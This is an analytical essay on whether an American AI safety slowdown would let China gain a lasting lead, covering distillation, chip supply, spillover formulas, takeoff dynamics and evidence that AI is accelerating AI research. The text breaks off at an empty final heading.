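Knowing that something can be done is especially useful to a developer with few chips. Suppose ten ideas for improving a model look promising but only one works, and testing each idea occupies a company's chips for a month. The leader needs five or six months on average to find the one that works, while a follower that already knows which idea worked needs only one month.

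Anthropic evidently thinks such knowledge would help its rivals. In October 2026 it gave evaluators at METR unusual access to its internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

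Researchers who change employers also bring knowledge that companies rarely publish, such as which experiments failed. But Chinese developers seem to depend on this less than one might expect. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about two hundred researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. They found that more than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had spent time at American institutions.

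### Open weights

Starting from an open-weight model saves a developer the cost of pre-training. Chinese companies used American open models this way when Meta's Llama was among the best available. Now that the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, downloading them mainly helps Chinese companies learn from one another. Those companies learn little from the downloads about what the closed American models have achieved since.

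### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower gain the abilities of a closed model without having its weights. The follower sends a stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to reproduce the good ones. Its model learns from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error.

DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation in its 2025 paper on R1, using a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. The model solved 47 percent of the problems in a demanding American mathematics contest after training by trial and error, and 73 percent after training instead on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheap and effective, but that surpassing the current limits of AI might still require stronger base models and more large-scale training.

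In that experiment the student could learn from the teacher's full reasoning. Amodei noted in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that some American companies hide their models' reasoning from customers partly to prevent this. He also said that a distilled model often has the same mannerisms as its teacher, and hoped someone would turn this into a statistical test.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Yet the strongest Chinese model that the US government's testing center had evaluated by April came from DeepSeek. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of how much a company gained. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping such use of its models.

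The delays to Chinese models this autumn are better evidence that distillation matters, though chip rules also contributed to them. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays at both DeepSeek and Z.AI. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the latest chip rule took effect only on November 19. Unless Z.AI's suppliers cut it off early, the rule can explain only part of the GLM-5.5 delay.

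Distillation is also partly a response to the shortage of chips. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) cites Matt Sheehan, who says Beijing relies on distillation because it has about a tenth of America's computing power.

### Theft

A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would still need chips to run the model, and would have to learn how the company made it before he could build the next one.

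There is much less public evidence about theft than about distillation. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with two Chinese companies. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* accuses the Chinese government and its companies of direct theft, sabotage and "distillation attacks". The institute, which former Trump officials founded, treats all three as one campaign. That makes it hard to tell how much of China's progress came from stolen secrets and how much from answers that American companies' own services supplied.

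In an Astral Codex Ten post on Chinese strategy, Alexander gives a rough estimate of how much copying helps overall. He writes that Chinese planners expect smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep them one to two years behind the US, instead of four to five. He bases this mostly on private conversations, and the measured lag is now shorter than either figure.

### How many chips each country has

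Ideas are of limited use to a developer without enough compute to test and apply them. The United States has nine or ten times as much total compute as China. Alexander also cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for how much compute each country would add in 2026.

| American policy on advanced chips | New US compute for each unit of new Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| No sales, and no smuggling | 31 |
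| No sales, but smuggling at its usual rate | 10 |
| Sales to China allowed | About 2 |

At Alexander's rate of one to two years of lead for a tenfold advantage, continued sales would shorten America's lead by 8 to 17 months if they reduced its total advantage from tenfold to twofold. The safety rules he examined would shorten it by a few days. Even if a tenfold advantage gives a lead of only seven months, Epoch AI's average gap, the sales would shorten the lead by about five months.

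The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Alexander doubts David Sacks's argument that selling chips to China gives it less reason to make its own, because the Chinese government wants independence from foreign suppliers and can keep paying for domestic chips while Chinese companies buy better foreign ones.

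### What Huawei can supply

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates how many chips are in one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. Their estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type.

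Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for such comparisons, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Each of the site's Huawei 910C chips does about three quarters of the work of an H100. The site has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Epoch AI's search found only two other Chinese sites that seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. It projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

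China's national totals are also low, so spreading its chips over more sites would not fully explain the gap. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they have about as much computing power as 690,000 H100s, or about 60 percent of Colossus 2's.

Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each one is weaker. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the two differences and finds that Huawei's total output is about 25 times smaller. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Epoch AI expects China to make much more of the fast memory that AI chips need, which would leave Nvidia with 11 times as much as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia will also get more computing out of each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would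 be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Software adds to the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that developers will train on Western chips whenever they can get them. Developers can still use Chinese chips at a higher cost, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that some training runs now use them.

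### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have made up for part of the shortage by renting American chips in foreign data centers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power available this way at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is more than twelve times Horinger's capacity.

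That forecast predates the American rule of November 19. The rule requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the government enforces the rule strictly, it will affect much more computing power than Huawei could replace in a year or two.

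Moonshot is especially exposed. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, may not appear until mid-2027, about a year after K3. That timing fits what unnamed sources told The Business Times about Moonshot's plans if it loses all foreign computing power. These are expectations about the next year, and the company has an interest in saying that the rule hurts.

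Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he worried less about rented chips than exported ones, because the United States could cut off access immediately, whereas a country that owns enough chips can make "model after model". A company that lost access would still keep the models it had already trained.

### Why training takes fewer chips than research

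On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that seem to weaken the case for chips as a limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of how well its models predict text after pre-training. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single run.

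The Horinger site in China already has enough chips for one frontier-sized run of that scale. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training used 40 percent of that speed, the site's 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. Training would take longer if Huawei's software left more of the chips' capacity unused or if other customers were using the site.

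backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this very bad news for attempts to slow the spread of AI by limiting compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, which leaves room for the largest ones, such as Mythos, to have used more.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it to run experiments, produce synthetic data and carry out reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The final training run is only a small part of the total compute, as it was in OpenAI's 2024 spending. A follower that knows which methods work can skip many of the experiments that a developer must run to find new ones.

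Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation that makes the difference easier to see. It comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress in algorithms ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A developer with a tenth of its rival's research compute and the same amount of labor would progress at about 35 percent of the rival's pace (0.1^0.45). To keep up through labor alone, it would need six to seven times the rival's labor. AI systems now do a growing share of that labor, and they also need chips.

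Yet before Kimi K3, Moonshot's capability scores had been rising almost as fast as OpenAI's. If Chinese developers could progress at only 35 percent of the American pace on their own, about two thirds of their progress would have to come from elsewhere, most likely spillover. This estimate is rough because the equation describes a single company and China may have more or better researchers than it assumes.

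### How much of a slowdown China would share

A simple formula combines the lead with the effects of following. Let *L* be the American lead, *d* the progress that the United States loses by slowing down (both in months), and *s* the share of that loss which China also suffers because it follows. The United States falls back by *d* and China by *sd*, so the new lead is

*L* − (1 − *s*)*d*.

If *s* is 0, Chinese progress does not depend on the United States, and each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month. If *s* is 1, China slows as much as the United States and the lead stays the same. The analysis that ChinaTechNews reported in September, which compares the United States to a speedboat pulling a water skier, implies a value close to 1. But unlike a skier, who depends entirely on the boat, Chinese developers make some progress through their own research. Amodei, who has reason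 to play down a competitor, told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's work in early 2025 contained some important innovations.

The table uses a lead of seven months, which is Epoch AI's average and is within the range of recent estimates. The two-month delay is about what a 60- to 90-day wait might cause by the time AI research is fully automated. Five months is the longest delay that wait might cause by a later milestone, and twelve months is roughly the effect of a tight cap on research compute.

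| American progress lost | Lead if *s* = 0 | Lead if *s* = 0.25 | Lead if *s* = 0.5 | Lead if *s* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 5 months | 2 | 3.25 | 4.5 | 5.75 |
| 12 months | −5 | −2 | 1 | 4 |

A negative number means that China is ahead. The United States loses its lead once *d* exceeds *L* ÷ (1 − *s*), which is 7 months if *s* is 0 and 14 months if *s* is 0.5. The United States therefore stays ahead after any delay of less than 7 months, but which country leads after a year's delay depends on *s*.

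Nobody has measured *s*, and it depends on what American companies slow down. If they delayed releases but continued their research, China would have weaker models to distil from while American capability kept growing, so the US lead would widen. Anthropic is close to this position now. According to 凤凰网, its best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Chinese companies cannot query the internal model through a customer account. If American companies slowed their research but released every improvement immediately, China could still distil from their best models, and *s* would be lower.

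An American slowdown would also take time to affect Chinese developers. They would still be months behind on the day it began, and could go on learning from what American developers had already shown. A two-month slowdown would therefore affect them little while it lasted, and a year-long one would affect them more.

### Why catching up is easier than overtaking

The formula treats *s* as fixed, but it should fall as China nears the frontier. A developer seven months behind still has seven months of American progress to learn from. When the gap is one month, little is left to copy, so a further American delay would slow China only slightly. Once China is ahead, an American delay may not slow it at all.

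On its own, a falling *s* would make a long slowdown more dangerous for the United States than the formula implies. But once a follower has nothing left to copy, it can advance only at the pace of its own research, so it can catch up much faster than it can pull ahead.

For a second example that includes both effects, suppose the United States stops completely, China's own research moves at 35 percent of the usual American pace, and copying supplies the other 65 percent when China is seven months behind. As the gap closes, copying contributes proportionally less.

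| Length of a complete US halt | Lead if China keeps its full pace | Lead if copying fades as the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 | 5.2 |
| 7 months | 0 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | −5 | −0.2 |
| 24 months | −17 | −4.4 |

China draws level after about eleven months instead of seven, and then gains only about a third of a month each month. If its own research moved at 70 percent of the American pace, it would draw level after about eight months. The two-year row matters most for the China argument. On these numbers, China would be less than five months ahead after two years, compared with almost a year and a half if it kept its present pace after taking the lead.

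China's independent pace could also rise. More chips would raise it, so selling China advanced chips would make an American slowdown riskier. If Chinese developers found a much better algorithm, or AI took over their research, the 35 percent figure would no longer be a useful guide.

### The United States as the follower

If the United States fell behind, most of the same channels would be open to it. American companies could read Chinese papers, see from Chinese products what was possible, and hire some of the people who had built them. Some American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Frontier developers could study the same weights, although building a better model is far harder than using one to answer customers.

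The Chinese government might not leave these channels open. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) sets out what the draft covers:

- Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas.
- Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.
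- Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt.
- New open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process.

China's commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

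For an American follower, the second point may be the most valuable, because distillation only requires asking a model questions. A Chinese company could forbid distillation in its terms of service or block suspicious accounts, as American companies do, but it would probably have as much trouble enforcing this as they have. Because public technology is exempt, Beijing also could not use these controls to take back models that Americans have already downloaded.

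Future open releases are less certain. Even a simple licensing process would let officials refuse a release they thought would help the United States too much. Chinese companies might also choose to stop releasing open models. Amodei told ChinaTalk that companies that begin with open weights often give them up when they need to make a profit, and a company with the world's best model could charge a lot for access.

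Chips give the United States an advantage as a follower that China has never had. If China were three months ahead and, with nothing left to copy, progressing at 35 percent of the usual American pace, American developers who returned to full speed would close the gap in less than five months without copying anything. Copying would shorten that time. This assumes that being ahead does not itself make AI research much faster.

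It also assumes that American companies are free to use their chips. Under Larsen and Dean's proposed cap, companies could use 15 percent of their compute to make models more capable, instead of the 64 percent in the proposal's example. If Chinese companies kept to 64 percent, America's nine-to-one advantage in total compute would become only about two to one in capability research. That is close to the ratio Alexander expects from unrestricted chip sales. But Congress could lift a cap and the chips would still be in American data centers, while it could not recall chips that Nvidia had sold to China.

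The US advantage in chips will not last forever. Amodei thought in early 2025 that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, and Alexander expects China's chip shortage to end sometime in the 2030s. If the United States fell behind in AI while it still had the advantage in chips, it would have the means to catch up quickly under ordinary conditions. If it fell behind after China had as many good chips, it would depend much more on what Chinese developers chose to reveal.

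## When a temporary lag would become permanent

Opponents of regulation predict that a safety rule would make the United States lose its lead in AI within months, which is hard to reconcile with their prediction that China would then keep the lead forever. If a few months of delay can end an American lead, a few months of Chinese delay or extra American effort should be able to end a Chinese one. The United States would also have about nine times as much compute as China to help it catch up.

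Both predictions can be true only if something changes after China takes the lead and before the United States can regain it. The change usually proposed is a takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement, in which the leader might move too far ahead for anyone to catch.

In this version of the claim, China gets a permanent lead only if the takeoff comes while China is ahead. If it comes earlier, while the United States is still ahead, the United States gets the permanent lead. If it comes after American developers have caught up, China's temporary lead makes no lasting difference. As a hypothetical example, if a rule put China ahead for 12 months of the next ten years, and the takeoff were equally likely to come at any time in those ten years, the chance of it coming while China was ahead would be 10 percent.

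The real chance could be higher, because Congress is most likely to pass a strict rule when AI is already speeding up research, which is also when a takeoff is most likely. It could also be lower, because an American slowdown would leave China less to copy and might delay the takeoff in both countries. Either way, anyone making the claim needs to estimate when the takeoff will come as well as how fast it will be.

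### What happens to a seven-month lag

Suppose the follower repeats the leader's path exactly, but seven months later, which is the average gap Epoch AI estimates. The lag in months stays the same, but the ratio between the two countries' capabilities changes in a way that depends on how AI improves.

With exponential growth, capability doubles every *T* months. A leader seven months ahead is therefore always 7 ÷ *T* doublings ahead, or 2^(7/*T*) times as capable as the follower. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At that pace, the leader's time horizon would be about 3.8 times the follower's, for example 27 hours compared with 7.

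With accelerating growth, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. A simple equation for this is

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*²,

where *A* is capability and *c* is a constant. Doubling *A* makes it grow four times as fast. In the equation, capability becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a blow-up. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the date only marks roughly when the takeoff would be at its fastest. When the leader is *τ* months from the blow-up, it is (*τ* + 7) ÷ *τ* times as capable as the follower.

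Growth might also level off, because good ideas run out or progress reaches a physical limit. The follower then keeps improving after the leader has almost stopped, and the ratio returns to 1.

| Growth | Situation | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Doubling every 12 months | 1.5 |
| Exponential | Doubling every 3.6 months | 3.8 |
| Exponential | Doubling every month | 128 |
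| Accelerating | Leader 24 months from the blow-up | 1.3 |
| Accelerating | Leader 7 months from it | 2 |
| Accelerating | Leader 1 month from it | 8 |
| Accelerating | Leader a quarter of a month from it | 29 |
| Levelling off | Leader halfway to the ceiling | 2.4 |
| Levelling off | 7 months later | 1.6 |
| Levelling off | 21 months later | 1.05 |

The rows for levelling off assume an S-shaped curve that begins with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

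These ratios are hard to interpret because capability has no agreed unit. METR measures it in hours, and the hours are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long humans take could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Epoch AI's index uses points, and a seven-month lag at a steady pace is a fixed number of points, not a ratio. Nobody knows what difference in hours or points would let one country dominate another.

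In all three cases the follower still reaches each level seven months after the leader, so acceleration alone doesn't make the lag permanent. The lag becomes permanent only if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did at the same level, or if the leader uses its months of superiority to stop the follower.

### How chips affect who gets there first

The United States and China would follow different paths because they have different amounts of compute. By the rough equation in the previous section, a developer with a tenth of its rival's research compute progresses at about 35 percent of the rival's pace. In the accelerating equation, that makes China's *c* about 35 percent of America's. China would have to be about 2.9 times as capable as the United States to reach the blow-up first.

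To meet that requirement, China has to be ahead by about 65 percent of the time the United States still needs, with the lead measured in months of progress at the American pace.

| Time the United States still needs | Lead China needs to get there first |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 15.6 months |
| 12 months | 7.8 months |
| 6 months | 3.9 months |
| 3 months | 2 months |

If China led by three months when the United States was a year from its own blow-up, the lead would be far too small to become permanent. China would still have to make progress that would take the United States nine months. That would take China almost 26 months, and the United States would pass it on the way. The same three-month lead would be enough if the United States were only four months from the blow-up.

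The claim is therefore strongest for a slowdown very late in the process. The table leaves out copying, which would help the United States catch up, and the chance that Chinese researchers find a much better algorithm, which would help China. If China had as many good chips as the United States, as it might sometime in the 2030s, any lead would let it finish first.

### Decisive strategic advantage

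A country that develops advanced AI first has only a head start unless it can use that lead to prevent its rivals from catching up. To do so, it would not need the extreme form of such a lead, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in 2014 and defined as an advantage in technology and other things "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

People usually associate a decisive strategic advantage with a fast takeoff. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) describes the standard version, in which an AI becomes superhuman relatively quickly and gains the advantage before anyone can respond. Many who expect slower progress have dismissed the possibility because they think rivals would always be close behind and could unite against the leader.

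Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that slow progress does not rule it out. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would have the ability to take over the world even if AI developed like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. His argument has four steps:

1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Warships went out of date within a decade or two in the nineteenth century, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten everyone in 1910.
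2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years to 0.3 years is worth as much as those 30 years.
3. Leads of that length are common in technology.
4. A leader could keep its lead for a few years. Spies and leakers would not work 10 to 100 times faster just because research did, and investors already fund AI companies that make no profit. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

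By this reasoning, a seven-month lead is equivalent to about 6 years in the industrial era if progress is 10 times faster than it was then, and 58 years if it is 100 times faster. The lead meets Kokotajlo's 30-year standard only if progress is at least about 51 times faster.

He says the historical comparisons are his own judgments. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans and expertise.

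Kokotajlo later decided that in the fourth step he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone finds new ideas ten times faster, a company needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. He compared two projects to identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If most new ideas are public, they push both projects forward and the lead in time shrinks.

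He still thinks such an advantage is possible, especially if one company does a large share of the important research. But the corrected argument depends on secrecy. As progress speeds up, a leader can keep its lead if it makes most of the discoveries and hides them, but the lead will shrink if it learns mostly from public research.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, if its economy grew fast enough to dwarf all the others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility and describes its own analysis as speculative and tentative.

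If all economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. AI that could do all mental and physical work would let a country turn its output into more AI workers, which would produce still more. Growth might then speed up as the economy got larger, and the largest economy would pull away. For one country to end up with nearly all of the world's output, its own output would eventually have to double at least every couple of years.

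The essay's replies to this argument narrow it considerably:

- Countries trade, so the rest of the world could form a larger bloc and grow faster than the leader. The leader needs more than half of world output, or allies who make up the difference. The United States has about a quarter now. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain from AI would take America's to about 70 percent.
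- No country makes everything it needs. Chip production alone depends on steps in many countries, so a leader that cut itself off would lose a lot of output at first. It might accept that if it expected to recover within weeks or months.
- Followers can copy. In the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew faster than the United States by adopting technologies that already existed.

Forethought thinks the most serious objection is that other countries could copy the leader. Even if an American company built the best AI, most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would be outside the United States. The company would earn more by selling its AI's help to a German manufacturer than by refusing, and the machines built with that help would then be in Germany. A government could forbid such sales, but it would give up income and have to persuade its own companies to obey.

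The essay concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. The most likely version, according to the essay, is that the United States and its allies extend their current chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could attempt the same with its own partners, and the essay suggests that a Chinese lead in AI might raise China's share of world output above half if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. But China would have to give up many of its export customers to keep the technology from them, which would be especially painful for a country that sells so many manufactured goods.

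### What could hold a leader back

AI research might speed up for a while and then run short of something that more AI can't supply, most likely compute, since researchers have to test their ideas by training models. The shortage would matter less if clever researchers could make do with fewer experiments.

The table's middle column uses the equation from the previous section, in which more labor can partly replace compute. The right-hand column assumes that a fifth of the work is waiting for experiments and can't be sped up.

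| Increase in research labor | Speed of progress if labor can partly replace compute | Speed of progress if a fifth of the work can't speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 13 times | 4.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 45 times | 5 times |

The two assumptions give almost the same answer at ten times the labor, so a company at that stage could not tell from its own results which was right. At a thousand times the labor, one leads to a rapid takeoff and the other to a faster version of ordinary progress. More chips would raise the limit, but chip factories take years to build.

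Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out. Suppose each doubling of capability lets AI do research 50 percent faster. If each doubling takes 30 percent more work than the last, it arrives in 13 percent less time. Growth would then be faster than exponential, and if the first doubling took 3.6 months, any number of doublings would fit into 27 months. If each doubling takes 50 percent more work, the doubling time stays the same and growth is exponential. If each takes 80 percent more work, it takes a fifth longer than the last. A moderate change in how quickly discoveries get harder can therefore change which kind of takeoff occurs.

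Even if software improved explosively, the leading country would still have to build robots and factories. If these doubled once a year, a country seven months ahead would have only one and a half times as many as its rival. The same lead would give it 128 times as many if they doubled about once a month. Superhuman AI engineers might shorten the time needed to build a factory, but they would at first depend on existing machines, suppliers and skilled workers. Some suppliers could wait and sell to a rival instead, such as the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

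Nuclear weapons limit what even a much stronger country can do. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A China with superintelligence would face the same problem with the United States. It would need a way to find American missile submarines or shoot down their missiles, and it would have to trust that technology without a real test. Superintelligence might eventually make this possible, but probably not through software alone.

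Nuclear deterrence protects a country's independence better than its place in a technological competition. The United States could be safe from conquest and still remain behind China in AI. China could try to keep it behind through hacking or trade restrictions that no American president would answer with a nuclear attack.

### Four conditions for permanence

For a Chinese lead of some months to become permanent, four things would have to be true at about the same time:

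1. AI progress keeps accelerating instead of moving once to a faster pace.
2. Little of what the leader learns spills over to the follower.
3. Progress doesn't reach a ceiling before the leader can use its advantage.
4. The leader is able and willing to block its rivals before they arrive.

For now, the chip shortage is in China. If the United States had a severe enough shortage, the fourth condition might not be needed, because the shortage alone would make the United States fall further behind.

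### Whether progress is accelerating

Most of the evidence from inside a frontier developer comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, they estimated that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

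Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable methods put the figure anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

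In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that if the estimate is right, AI must be helping researchers far more than the doubling suggests. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

- A model's capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
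- Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If these are about equally important, labor must have increased by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed today may be about ten times.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about twelve times, which is close, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

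Whether the lag becomes permanent depends on whether the speedup compounds. A company that doubles its speed once halves its doubling time but still grows exponentially. To show accelerating growth, METR would have to find that the speedup keeps rising, from two times the old speed to three and then five.

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the public scores look more like a single speedup at each company, followed by improvement at a fairly steady rate. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and the company may have adopted the same technique later than OpenAI did.

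Epoch AI found something similar across the industry. Progress on three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, continued at the same pace.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could support the single-step reading, in which progress jumped at Mythos and was otherwise steady. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, because adding the latest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. That change is small compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It fits a rising speed, but also a constant one that analysts can now measure better.

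Many forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, whose equation the estimates above use, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is met when AI has doubled the pace of progress or soon will. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed.

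### What the pretraining figures add

A second kind of evidence is the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The company's chief scientist published these losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use the measure to agree on common limits to progress.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to loss data from 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

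A takeoff might begin with a sharp bend of that kind, but the bend also has an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power it already had. The pace should slow once the backlog runs out, so models released in 2027 will be a good test of this explanation.

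Loss is also a poor measure of capability. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model could do far more. Almost all of that progress came from later stages of training. Kaplan lists the same problem among the drawbacks of using loss to set limits. In 2026, loss has dropped sharply, but METR's and Epoch AI's capability indexes show no matching acceleration. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, and using them better can raise test scores without lowering loss.

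Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal measure of capability had risen steadily. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The October account is better evidence because it includes measurements. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer models, or he may have used the term for any help that AI gives its developers.

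AI is therefore speeding up research for at least one leading developer, probably by a lot. But there is still little evidence that each speed-up causes a larger one.

Even a one-time doubling in the pace of progress could affect the gap with China. Suppose American developers, seven months ahead, double their pace, and Chinese developers do the same seven months later, when their models reach the same level. The United States would then be ahead by twice as much progress, but still by seven months. Now suppose Chinese developers lacked the chips to speed up at all. After a year, their models would match American models from 9.5 months earlier, which is how the gap is usually measured, but they would need another 19 months to reach the American level at that point.

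### Secrecy, ceilings and blocking

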